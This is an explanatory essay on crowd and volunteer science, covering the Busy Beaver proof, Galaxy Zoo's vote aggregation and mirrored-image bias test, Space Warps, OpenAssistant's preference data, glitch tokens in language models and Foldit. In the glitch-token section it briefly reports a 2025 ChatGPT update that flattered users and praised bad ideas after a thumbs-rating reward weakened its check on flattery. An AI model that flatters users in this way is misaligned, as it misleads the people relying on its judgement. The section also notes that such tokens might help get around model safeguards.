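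Tristan Stérin launched the Challenge in 2022. Volunteers wrote "deciders", programs that can prove whole families of machines run forever. Before the group relied on a decider, another contributor had to reproduce it independently and get matching results, and somebody had to write a proof that the method was correct. This made the results much more trustworthy, but people had to do the work twice.

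In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in the proof assistant Coq. It replaced the old checking procedure and generated the list of machines inside Coq, which the group had thought would take too much computing power. The proof drew on most of the previous two years' work and added important new ideas. To verify the result, a reader who trusts Coq only needs to read a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. Coq experts later reviewed the proof, partly to check that it did not rely on a bug in Coq.

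Nobody needed to know who mxdys was to accept the result. Blanchard and colleagues think that welcoming anonymous contributors helped people feel at ease. Most participants had no academic affiliation, and many were students or worked in software. They managed without a leader as famous as Tao, which partly answers Commelin's worry.

Participation was still very uneven. Of about 1,300 members of the chat server, about 400 had ever posted and about 100 were active in a given month. The paper names 19 individual authors. Coq could check the proof, but people still had to follow the discussion, which ran to 135,000 chat messages. Many newcomers said it overwhelmed them, and the group needed "research maintainers" to keep track of what it had learned.

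### Choosing a problem to fit the method

Bolan and colleagues say they chose their problem because it suited crowds and computers and was of some mathematical interest. Tao restricted it to single laws, rather than combinations of several, to keep the pilot "as simple as possible". The project is therefore good evidence of what volunteers can do when a problem meets nearly all five conditions, but little evidence of how many research problems do. Anyone who wants to copy the workflow in AI safety needs questions whose answers a program can check.

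The Busy Beaver problem dates from 1962 and was not designed for an online crowd, so its solution is somewhat better evidence that the method works on problems people already cared about. The volunteers were also lucky, because they could not rule out in advance that one of the five-state machines was equivalent to a famous unsolved problem. They have already found about a dozen six-state machines that seem this hard, and Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value for six states.

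Dividing the work into independent parts does little to reduce this risk when the goal requires every part. A single undecided machine would have left the fifth Busy Beaver value unproved, even if volunteers had settled millions of others. The Equational Theories Project, by contrast, could leave one finite case open and still publish millions of useful answers.

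## How do thousands of untrained volunteers produce reliable data?

The astronomers who ran Galaxy Zoo gave each galaxy to several volunteers independently and combined their answers. They relied on this redundancy because they had no program that could check a volunteer's judgment of a galaxy's shape the way a proof assistant can check a stranger's proof.

The astronomers behind the Galaxy Zoo project asked the public to classify galaxies because they had far more photographs than they could inspect. Kevin Schawinski, a doctoral student at Oxford, had looked through about 50,000 galaxies, but the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly a million. A program could have sorted them by colour, since most spiral galaxies are blue and most ellipticals (smooth galaxies without arms) are red, but it would have missed the exceptions, which Schawinski wanted to study. *Galaxy Zoo* (Fortson,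 Masters and colleagues, 2011) reports that he and his colleague Chris Lintott hoped 5,000 volunteers would each classify one galaxy a day. At that rate, having five people look at each galaxy would have taken about three years. The site received about eight million classifications in its first ten days.

### From clicks to a catalogue

*Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes how the project tested newcomers in its first phase. They read a short tutorial and then classified 15 galaxies that team members had already classified. Anyone who got more than 11 right could begin. These galaxies were gold-standard items, which are items with known answers that organisers use to train or test contributors. The team kept the test easy to attract as many people as possible.

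The site then showed one galaxy at a time beside six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (such as one seen edge-on), merger, and "star or don't know". None of the buttons suited unexpected objects such as Hanny's Voorwerp, a glowing cloud of gas that one volunteer noticed. About 100,000 people took part, and the 893,212 images received an average of 38 classifications each. A typical volunteer classified about 30 galaxies, while a few people classified more than 100,000 each.

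The team first removed bogus data. It discarded everything from 36 accounts that had classified at least two galaxies more than five times each, which suggested an automated script or a faulty browser. If anyone else had classified a galaxy twice, only the first answer counted. These two steps removed about 4% of the data.

The simplest way to combine the remaining answers is to count every vote equally. Lintott and colleagues also tried giving more weight to people who tended to agree with the majority:

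1. Every volunteer starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each galaxy, a program adds up the weights of the people who chose each category. The total is that category's score.
3. Each volunteer's new weight is the average score of the categories they chose, over all the galaxies they classified. The program rescales the weights so that their mean is 1.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

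This reduces the influence of careless people, but it also penalises anyone who is more careful than the majority. It changed few classifications but let more galaxies pass the next test.

A galaxy entered the "clean" sample if it had more than ten votes and at least 80% of the vote, weighted or unweighted, went to one category. The "superclean" sample required 95%. If the three spiral buttons count as one category, the weighted clean sample contains about 319,000 objects, just over a third of the total, and the superclean sample contains about 64,000. Much of the catalogue's reliability therefore comes from leaving out galaxies that volunteers disagreed about.

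Lintott and colleagues compared the clean sample with three catalogues made by professionals. In one, three experts had classified 2,275 galaxies, 1,300 of which were also in the clean sample. Of the galaxies that volunteers called elliptical, the experts had classified 92% as elliptical or lenticular, a closely related type. For the superclean sample, this rose to 99%. The volunteers also called 1,676 galaxies elliptical that Schawinski had left out of his list of ellipticals. Lintott and colleagues think this was mostly because the tutorial had not mentioned discs, which make astronomers reluctant to call a galaxy elliptical.

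These comparisons provide little evidence about the harder galaxies, where professionals disagree too. Fortson and colleagues cite a study in which six experts classified 830 galaxies on a much finer scale and all agreed on only 1% of them.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose nine volunteers choose between two answers, and each is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right when at least five of the nine are right. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

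C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. Adding up the results for *k* = 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 gives 0.90, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. With 39 such volunteers, it is right more than 99% of the time.

If each volunteer is right only 45% of the time, adding people makes the group less likely to be right. The same calculation gives 38% for a group of nine and about 26% for 39.

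If volunteers choosing between two answers are right less than half the time, something must be misleading them. For example, the arms of a distant spiral galaxy are too blurred to see, so it looks like a smooth elliptical, and most volunteers will call it one however many of them look. This is a shared bias, an error that most contributors make in the same direction. Voting cannot remove it. The level of agreement does not reveal it either, because 35 votes out of 39 look the same whether the 35 people are right or wrong.

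### The mirrored galaxies

The best-known bias in Galaxy Zoo concerned the direction in which spiral arms wind. The physicist Longo had reported that spiral galaxies seemed to rotate in one direction more often than the other, which would have been a major discovery. The volunteers' classifications at first appeared to support him. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, counted 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones in the clean sample. If both kinds were equally common, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

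The team then took a sample of 91,303 objects and put two kinds of altered image on the site: mirror images, and black-and-white versions that were not mirrored. An anticlockwise galaxy winds clockwise in a mirror, so if the surplus were real, the mirrored images should have shown a surplus of clockwise galaxies. They didn't:

| Average share of the vote | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
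| Black-and-white images | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Mirrored images | 5.6% | 5.9% |

Volunteers favoured "anticlockwise" for both the original and the mirrored images. When Land and colleagues took a random sample and kept only galaxies that met the 80% threshold both before and after mirroring, they found 739 clockwise and 739 anticlockwise galaxies.

More votes on the original images could not have settled the matter, because a real excess of anticlockwise galaxies and a slight preference among volunteers for answering "anticlockwise" would produce the same surplus. In mirrored images, a real excess would show up as a clockwise surplus, while the volunteers' preference would still produce an anticlockwise one. The team could run this test without knowing the right answer for any galaxy, because it knew that mirroring should reverse every correct answer.

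The bias was too small to make the clean labels wrong, because a wrong label would have required about 35 strangers to press the same wrong button for the same galaxy. But the bias made it slightly easier for anticlockwise galaxies to reach the 80% threshold, which distorted the totals. A dataset can therefore be accurate item by item and still lead to a false conclusion about the whole.

Land and colleagues could not tell whether the bias towards anticlockwise classifications arose because people see anticlockwise patterns more easily or because of the site's design. They corrected the totals by lowering the threshold for classifying a galaxy as clockwise to 78%. *Does the Universe Have a Handedness?* (2008) objected that this correction assumes the same bias for all galaxies, although the direction is much easier to see in large, bright ones. Land and colleagues had themselves called the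 correction crude and warned against using it to compare totals within part of the sample.

The test also made volunteers classify more carefully while it was running, so the team could compare altered images only with other images classified during the same period.

### Giving better volunteers more weight

If organisers know how accurate each volunteer is, they can get more reliable results by weighting votes than by counting them equally. When volunteers sort items into two kinds, the vote of someone who is right with probability *p* should get a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds that they are right. This assumes that volunteers make mistakes independently and that each volunteer is equally accurate on both kinds of item.

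Suppose one volunteer who is right 90% of the time says "spiral", and three who are each right 60% of the time say "elliptical". Using natural logarithms, the first volunteer has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, or 1.22 together, so "spiral" wins. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the galaxy is a spiral is about 73%. Six volunteers who are each right 60% of the time would have to agree to outweigh the first. A volunteer who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 45% of the time gets a negative weight, because their answer is slight evidence for the opposite.

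Gold-standard items are the most direct way to measure accuracy, but in 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that works when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each person gives each answer to each type of item. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Galaxy Zoo's weighting is similar but gives each person a single number, whereas Dawid and Skene's method can distinguish someone who misses real spirals from someone who calls almost every galaxy a spiral. But it still relies on agreement, so if most people share a bias, it will treat the biased answers as accurate.

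### Space Warps and the retirement of easy images

Space Warps, a later project, asked volunteers to find gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or multiple images. About 37,000 people made 11 million classifications of some 430,000 images in eight months (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015, *Space Warps*). The team expected only about one image in 5,000 to contain a lens, so most of the work was rejecting images without one.

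The team mixed gold-standard images in with the rest. Some were real photographs with a simulated lens added, and others were photographs in which experts had found no lenses. These tests made up 40% of the first images a newcomer saw, and their share eventually fell to 10%. Volunteers knew that some images were tests but not which ones, and they got feedback right after each test. This helped them learn what lenses look like and stay alert, and it let the team measure their accuracy.

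For each volunteer, a program estimated two probabilities: that they would mark an image that contained a lens, and that they would reject an image that didn't. After every answer, it updated the probability that the image contained a lens. Suppose a volunteer marks 80% of images with a lens and 10% of images without one. If they mark an image, the odds that it contains a lens rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If they reject it, the odds fall by a factor of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Even someone who always gave the wrong answer would be useful, because the program would learn to reverse their answers.

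The program stopped showing an image once the probability that it contained a lens fell below one in ten million. An image became a candidate when the probability passed 95%. With volunteers like the one in the example, six identical answers in a row would be enough for either result. In practice an image needed about ten answers, far fewer than the 38 that Galaxy Zoo collected, and volunteers spent the time saved on new images. Galaxy Zoo still collects many votes per image when it has no other help. In a recent round, at least 40 volunteers classified each image in the first batch, and fewer were needed once a neural network assisted (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025, *Galaxy Zoo*).

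When Marshall and colleagues tested their method on the simulated lenses, it found about 90% of them with very few false alarms. When all votes counted equally, the figure stayed below 80% in the first stage of the search and below 60% in the harder second stage. Weighting may have mattered more than in Galaxy Zoo because each image had fewer votes, so good and bad volunteers were less likely to balance out. The method would probably find less than 90% of real lenses, because the team had chosen simulated ones that were fairly easy to see. Volunteers could also read a forum discussion of an image before classifying it, so their answers were not fully independent.

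### When the experts disagree

A newer Space Warps project used images from the Euclid space telescope and asked volunteers to grade candidates as definite, probable, possible or non-lenses. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 150,000 classifications from 769 people. For non-lenses, one researcher's answer was worth only 1.9 volunteers' answers. Using the volunteers as a filter would have removed 70% of the non-lenses before any researcher saw them, but also 1.5% of the definite and probable lenses.

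Both researchers and volunteers found the middle grades much harder. Holloway and colleagues treated the researchers' consensus as the correct answer, but they stress that grading is subjective and that a group of five or fewer researchers can easily settle on a different grade from a larger group. They would prefer to give each candidate a probability of being a lens and calibrate it against confirmed cases. A planned survey should make this possible by measuring the distances of about 10,000 lenses. Astronomers can therefore hope to settle disagreements about a faint arc, which is often impossible when people disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better.

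### OpenAssistant

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's judgements of which replies are better. In 2023 most large collections of such judgements belonged to companies, so a group of open-source developers asked volunteers to create a free one, *OpenAssistant Conversations*. The paper of the same name (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed. The collection contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings.

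The organisers divided each conversation into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening request, another replied in the role of the assistant, and others reviewed and ranked the replies. If somebody left, the project kept everything they had finished. But writing opening requests was so much more popular than other tasks that the organisers held a lottery to decide which requests to continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 were still a single request waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 were complete.

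Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, three people reviewed each reply for spam, guideline breaches and quality, and three ranked the competing replies. The guidelines put accuracy and helpfulness first, and they placed admitting ignorance below a correct reply but above a wrong one.

A program merged the rankings with a variant of a voting method devised by Nicolaus Tideman. The method counts how many people prefer each reply to each of the others, then accepts these pairwise results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third person ranks them B, A, C, then all three put A and B above C, and two put A above B, so the merged order is A, B, C. The order would be the same if all three had agreed, so it does not show whether anyone dissented.

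Quality control relied mainly on points and moderators. Volunteers earned more points when others ranked their replies highly and lost points when others marked those replies as spam. Moderators reviewed flagged messages, much as maintainers review changes to software. The points, like Galaxy Zoo's weights, rewarded people for matching the majority.

Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of people wrote a large share of the data, so those people's views probably carry too much weight. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. The survey went out on the project's chat server, so it may not describe the other 13,000 or so contributors well.

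The labels also did not match their use. Volunteers mostly ranked replies written by other people. Kilcher and colleagues used these rankings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, but then used it to score replies written by a language model. The final models did not improve as consistently as in earlier work by OpenAI, whose labellers had ranked the model's own replies. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this difference was part of the reason.

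### Disagreement that voting should not remove

Suppose 70% of people find a chatbot's joke harmless and 30% find it hateful. By the same arithmetic as before, a majority of nine volunteers will call it harmless about 90% of the time. Majority voting removes mistakes when volunteers classify galaxies, but here it hides the opinion of nearly a third of the public. Weighting volunteers by agreement hides that opinion further, because it treats people in the minority as unreliable. If the volunteers are mostly young men, the real share of people who find the joke hateful may be larger still.

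Organisers can avoid some of this by asking narrower questions. A question such as "Does this reply contain somebody's phone number?" has a right answer, so gold-standard items and voting both work. For questions of taste or values, it is better to publish how the votes divided and, if possible, who gave which answer. Controls like the mirrored galaxies are useful for both kinds of question. For instance, organisers can show two replies in one order to half the volunteers and in the opposite order to the rest. If the reply on the left gets more votes in both groups, position is influencing the volunteers.

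### Answers copied from a language model

OpenAssistant's volunteers could ask ChatGPT to write their replies, a problem Galaxy Zoo did not have in 2007. The organisers forbade this, banned people they caught and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", though volunteers could pass the search by deleting those phrases. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could not remove all the copied text.

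Copying is especially harmful when volunteers vote, because it makes their mistakes depend on one another. Suppose five of nine volunteers paste in the same model's answer, and the model and the other four volunteers are each right 70% of the time. The five always form a majority, so the group is right 70% of the time, instead of the 90% it would reach if all nine answered independently. The organisers would see more agreement and might trust the result more. Dawid and Skene's method could make this worse by giving the five extra weight.

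Gold-standard items detect answers copied from an AI model only if the model gets those items wrong, so organisers would have to keep finding new items as models improve. If organisers want to learn what people prefer, a copied answer is useless even when it is good.

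## How do volunteers find things nobody asked them to look for?

Voting works for classifying galaxies because most volunteers give the right answer. An unexpected discovery may need only one volunteer, but that person has to notice something the organisers never asked about and tell somebody who can follow it up.

### Hanny's Voorwerp

A few weeks after Galaxy Zoo opened in July 2007, a Dutch schoolteacher named Hanny van Arkel noticed a bright, ragged patch beside a spiral galaxy called IC 2497. The site's buttons only let volunteers classify the galaxy, so she asked about the patch on the project's forum. According to Fortson and colleagues, she was the first volunteer to ask about it, though not the first to see it.

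The organisers set up a forum they had not planned because emails from the public had swamped them within two weeks of the launch. They hoped experienced volunteers could answer some of the questions. Volunteers soon offered to moderate the forum, and also used it to collect "weird and wonderful" images.

Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *'Hanny's Voorwerp', a quasar light echo?*, reported the first follow-up observations, with van Arkel as a co-author. ("Voorwerp" is Dutch for "object".) The patch turned out to be a huge cloud of glowing gas, almost the same distance from Earth as IC 2497. The team could find no source inside the cloud for the energy that made it glow.

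A quasar, the brilliant centre of a galaxy where gas is falling into a giant black hole, could have lit the cloud. But the centre of IC 2497 is faint, and *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar* (Keel, Lintott and colleagues, 2012) describes two possible explanations. Dust might hide a quasar from Earth but not from the cloud. Or the quasar might have faded, in which case the cloud is a light echo. Light that travels by way of the cloud takes a longer route to Earth, so the cloud still shows the quasar as it used to be.

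X-ray observations favoured the second explanation. They showed no sign of a hidden quasar, and the X-rays from the galaxy's centre were about ten thousand times too weak to account for the cloud. After adding data from the Hubble Space Telescope, Keel and colleagues concluded that the quasar's output had fallen by a factor of more than 100 within the last 100,000 to 200,000 years. Astronomers had watched quasars vary over hours and decades, but had only indirect evidence about changes over thousands of years.

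William Keel then followed up the teacher's question by searching for similar clouds with forum members, which gave astronomers a sample they could study statistically. *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (Marshall, Lintott and Fletcher, 2015) reports that they found more than forty, and that about a third of the galaxies involved showed signs of a large drop in output.

### The Green Peas and an odd star

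Volunteers did much of the follow-up on the Green Peas themselves. On the forum they had begun to collect small, round, green galaxies, which they called "Peas". Each Galaxy Zoo image linked to professional survey data that included the galaxy's spectrum, a measurement of how much light it gives off at each wavelength. Volunteers noticed that the Peas all shone unusually brightly at a wavelength produced by oxygen. They taught one another how to recognise a Pea, exchanged scientific papers and eventually found more than 250.

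After several months, the project assigned Carie Cardamone, a graduate student at Yale, to moderate the discussion. She worked with the volunteers and led the full analysis, published in 2009. The Peas are dwarf galaxies that form stars extremely fast for their mass. Marshall, Lintott and Fletcher point out that these volunteers had not arrived wanting to study spectra. They became curious while classifying galaxies, and they learned to study spectra in the community that had formed around that simpler task.

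Only a minority of Galaxy Zoo's users took part in forum discussions, and that share shrank as the project matured. A later project, Planet Hunters, therefore built discussion into the task. Volunteers checked graphs of a star's brightness for the small dips caused by a planet passing in front of it. After each graph, the site asked whether they wanted to discuss it. More experienced volunteers searched the resulting posts for promising cases and analysed them, often in Excel.

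The project's strangest find was the star KIC 8462852. A giant planet typically blocks about 1% of a star's light, but this star sometimes dimmed by about a fifth, at irregular intervals. Programs that search for planets look mainly for dips that repeat regularly, whereas volunteers could remark that the graph looked bizarre. Later observations pointed to fine dust as the cause, though the dust's origin remains uncertain.

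### The words that ChatGPT could not repeat

A similar discovery came from work on language models. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so researchers can treat embeddings as positions in a space and group tokens that lie close together.

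Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were developing a method for finding prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. As part of that work, they grouped tokens and looked up the one nearest the centre of each group, expecting a typical member. Instead, the same few strange strings kept appearing, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint" (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*). A Google search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered "distribute".

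They then asked a version of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. After a second round of tests with ChatGPT, 374 tokens remained. They judged 241 of these "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website", and the other 133 "truly weird". GPT-3 responded to one of the weird tokens with "You are a banana" and to some others with evasions or insults.

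These tokens became known as glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, also tested whether any unfamiliar string would cause the same trouble. They showed GPT-J, an open model, three examples of copying and then gave it a new string to copy. It copied all 100 ordinary words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. The fault therefore lay in how the model handled those tokens.

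Rumbelow and Watkins were probably not volunteers, since MATS's page for the post lists both as fellows, and MATS pays fellows a stipend. But they worked outside OpenAI, and nobody had asked them to look for tokens that a model could not repeat.

The people who replied to them were more clearly volunteers. In the comments on the original post, one reader found a list that contained several of the strange names, and another explained where the list came from. The names were usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times.

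### How a token goes untrained

The usernames suggested how the fault arises:

1. Before training a model, developers choose its vocabulary by running a program on a large body of text. The program starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs that occur often. A username that appears a hundred thousand times can become a single token.
2. The developers then train the model on a different body of text. If that text contains few or none of the counting forum's comments, the username hardly ever appears.
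3. Each token's embedding starts out with arbitrary values. Training gives it useful ones mainly through text that contains the token, so the username's embedding stays close to where it started or shrinks towards zero.
4. Training also teaches the model which tokens to produce. Since the username is almost never the right next token, the model learns to give it a very low probability.
5. When a user types the username, the model receives an embedding that means almost nothing to it. It guesses at the meaning, and it can't easily copy the token because it has learned not to produce it.

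A nonsense string causes no such trouble because the program splits it into short, familiar tokens.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) provides good evidence for this explanation. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from the same dataset they trained the model on. Land and Bartolo tested its 993 most suspicious tokens, and only 10 proved faulty. The developers of OLMo reused that vocabulary but trained on different text, and more than 170 of 993 tokens failed the same test. The two models differ in other ways, but a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used for training would produce this pattern.

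### From a curiosity to a routine check

Rumbelow and Watkins originally noticed that the odd tokens lay near the centre of the vocabulary. This clue proved unreliable, because in the largest GPT-2 model such tokens tended to lie as far from the centre as possible. Land and Bartolo found clues that worked on many more models. In most models, an untrained token has an unusually small input embedding. Where a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, they instead measured how closely each token resembled others known to be unused.

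They took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and gave the model prompts that would make it repeat almost any normal token. If the model never gave the token even a 1% chance, they counted it as faulty. To see how many faulty tokens this shortcut missed, they also tested all 49,575 tokens in OLMo's vocabulary and found 191. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens had found 175 of them, or about 92%.

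Every model Land and Bartolo examined had some faulty tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. They warn that such tokens can break software that relies on a model and might help people get around its safeguards. After hearing from them, developers fixed several related faults, including one in Google's Gemma models. Land and Bartolo recommend checking for untrained tokens after a small test run, before paying for the full training.

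Later researchers have built other detectors. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes one that looks for dense clusters of unusual embeddings and another that looks for tokens after which the model's predictions are most uncertain.

Recent models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classifies 11.86% of the vocabulary of one such model, Qwen3.8-27B, as glitch tokens. It counts any token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its letters. A model can miscount the letters of a word it understands, so the figure does not mean that the fault has become ten times more common.

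Some of these failures still matter to users. In one example, a model described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", but gave the right answer, a library of icons, when the name had a space in it. The repair replaces each faulty token with shorter tokens that spell the same text. Across ten models, it fixed about 85% of the faulty tokens without changing the models.

### Oddities that users noticed in 2025 and 2026

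Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. The GPT-6 report comes from OpenAI's public developer forum. The companies keep these models' weights private, so outsiders can show that a model mishandles a string but cannot measure the string's embedding to find out why.

In April 2025, many users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and praise bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened its existing check on flattery. Users had noticed the flattery, but only OpenAI had the records needed to find its cause.

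In 2025, users also found that many chatbots produced a string of wrong emoji and apologies when asked for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, examined a model with public weights and found that it seemed to form an internal representation of a seahorse emoji and then, having no token for one, output a near match such as a fish or a horse. It is less clear why so many models respond as if the emoji exists, though many people misremember one too.

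Volunteers sometimes cannot test their explanation for an oddity they find. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of GPT-3's answers in their tests contained the fragment "newcom", which is not a glitch token. They suspected that the fragment had an unusual position among GPT-3's embeddings. They could not test this because OpenAI had not published those embeddings, and the models whose embeddings they could examine, GPT-2 and GPT-J, did not show the effect.

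### What such finds require

These cases suggest that unexpected discoveries depend partly on how many people see the material. Suppose each person who sees a strange image has a 2% chance of asking about it, independently of the others. With 38 viewers, Galaxy Zoo's average, the chance that at least one person asks is 1 − 0.98^38, or about 54%. With the ten or so viewers that Space Warps needed, it is about 18%. A project that saves labour by showing each image to fewer people may therefore make fewer unexpected discoveries.

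People must also be free to spend time on something that may come to nothing. Marshall, Lintott and Fletcher note that a fruitless line of research can damage a professional's career, while volunteers can follow whatever interests them. Rumbelow and Watkins were probably paid, but they were able to put their original project aside for a while.

An observation also has to reach somebody who can interpret it. Van Arkel had a forum that professional astronomers read, and Cardamone could turn a collection of green galaxies into a scientific result. Rumbelow and Watkins posted on an online forum whose readers included people who recognised the usernames and people who understood how models are trained.

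Finally, following up a discovery requires data. The volunteers who collected Peas had access to the same spectra as professionals. Rumbelow and Watkins could study the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, but ChatGPT was changing from day to day, and by 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched the fault. The change was good for users but removed the behaviour that researchers wanted to study.

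### The reports that led nowhere

Successful finds make this kind of volunteering look more productive than it is, because few people count the useless reports. Suppose an expert needs five minutes to assess a report and one report in a thousand leads to a discovery. Each discovery would take about 83 hours of expert time, not counting follow-up. That would be little time to spend finding another Voorwerp, but a lot for another "bsite". Nobody can calculate the real rate without a record of the useless reports.

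Good observations also get lost. One of the glitch tokens, TPPStreamerBot, is the name of a Reddit bot. Its creator commented that he had seen a language model produce the name for no apparent reason well before Rumbelow and Watkins published their post. Another reader linked to an earlier study of GPT-2's embeddings. Like the volunteers who saw the Voorwerp before van Arkel, these earlier observers are known only because somebody else later pursued the same oddity.

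## How did Foldit turn a research problem into a game?

Players of Foldit, an online game about the shapes of proteins, bend and twist a protein on the screen and see their score rise or fall as they do so. The score shows them at once whether a move has helped, whereas a volunteer who notices something odd usually has to wait for an expert to say whether it matters.

### How a protein folds

A cell builds each protein by linking smaller molecules called amino acids into a chain, in an order set by its DNA. The chain then folds into a compact shape that largely determines what the protein can do. That shape is difficult to observe directly, so biochemists want to calculate it from the order of the amino acids.

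Researchers know in principle what to look for, because a protein normally settles into the shape with the lowest energy, where the forces between its atoms are most favourable. A program called Rosetta can estimate the energy of any proposed shape. But even a small protein has around 1,000 joints and angles that can vary, and most large changes make atoms collide, which raises the energy. A program that searches for lower energies can therefore get stuck in a local minimum, a shape that every small change makes worse even though a much better one exists.

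The biochemist David Baker, whose laboratory develops Rosetta, had asked volunteers to run it on their home computers, where a screensaver showed them the protein as it folded. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, he recalls that some volunteers wrote to say the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better. He discussed this with a computer scientist while hiking, and the two of them thought of making a game.

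### What the players do

Foldit opened to the public in May 2008. Cooper, Treuille and colleagues explain in *The challenge of designing scientific discovery games* how they reduced the biochemistry to four rules: keep atoms from overlapping, fill empty spaces, put the water-avoiding parts on the inside, and form hydrogen bonds, which hold the protein together. Spiky red balls mark overlapping atoms, and blue bars mark hydrogen bonds.

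Players pull on the chain with the mouse, freeze parts of it or attach rubber bands. Buttons run simplified versions of Rosetta's routines. "Shake" rearranges the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain, and "wiggle" makes many small adjustments that lower the energy. The score is Rosetta's energy estimate with the sign reversed, so lower energy earns a higher score.

Nobody knows the highest possible score for an unsolved protein, so players compete to beat one another, usually for a week per puzzle. They can also form groups and improve each other's solutions. Solo players complained that a group member could take a teammate's solution and jump to the top, so Foldit's developers created separate rankings for solo work and for improving other people's solutions.

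Foldit's score lets beginners search without understanding the chemistry, because it shows them whether each change helps. It also lets the organisers rank thousands of entries without a judge. They don't need to know who made a shape or read an explanation of it.

### Players against Rosetta

Cooper, Khatib and Treuille (2010), in *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, compared players with an automated Rosetta method on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. Both started from the same model or models. Once the true structures were known, the team compared each side's highest-scoring shape with the true structure by measuring a kind of average distance between matching atoms, in ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre).

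The players did better than Rosetta on five of the ten proteins and about equally well on three. Rosetta came closer on the other two, but its answers were still basically wrong. Two of the players' wins were large, with errors of 1.4 and 1.8 ångströms against Rosetta's 4.5 and 3.7. In another, the players were off by 5.7 ångströms and Rosetta by 6.6, so the players' answer was about as inaccurate as Rosetta's answers in its two wins. Ten puzzles and one rival method are limited evidence, but they show that people could sometimes find shapes the program missed.

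The clearest example was a protein in which two neighbouring strands had to change places. To swap them, a player had to pull much of the structure apart, which made the score worse before it got better. The top player persisted through these bad scores. Rosetta tried some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energy was too high.

Only 8% of the players made the swap, but that was enough because the organisers could use the score to pick out the best shapes and ignore the rest. In Galaxy Zoo, a correct answer from 8% of volunteers would have been outvoted. Adding weak players does little harm in a search like Foldit's, though it can make the result of a vote worse.

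Players did worse when they had to start from a straight chain. On one protein, their best-scoring shape was 6.9 ångströms from the true structure, compared with 5.8 for Rosetta's. They were better at seeing what was wrong with a partly correct shape than at building one from scratch.

### The monkey virus protein

Foldit's best-known result concerns an enzyme from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes a form of AIDS in monkeys. The enzyme, a protease, helps new virus particles mature. HIV has a similar protease that works only when two copies join, so a drug that kept the copies apart might disable it. The monkey virus protease forms crystals as a single copy, and its structure could help chemists design such a drug.

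Passing X-rays through a crystal gives only part of the information needed to work out a structure. Crystallographers can often recover the rest if they start from a roughly correct model. For more than a decade, no model of this protease had been good enough. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) reports that even a newer Rosetta method had failed, although it worked in over half of cases with similarly good starting models.

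In December 2010 the team gave players three weeks and ten rough models made with a different laboratory technique. According to Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011), in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*, players produced more than a million models. A group called the Contenders produced the successful one. The player spvincent combined pieces of the starting models into a much better shape, grabhorn improved the core, and mimi tucked in a misplaced loop. Within hours of testing this model against the X-ray data, the researchers knew it was almost certainly right. They finished the structure a few days later.

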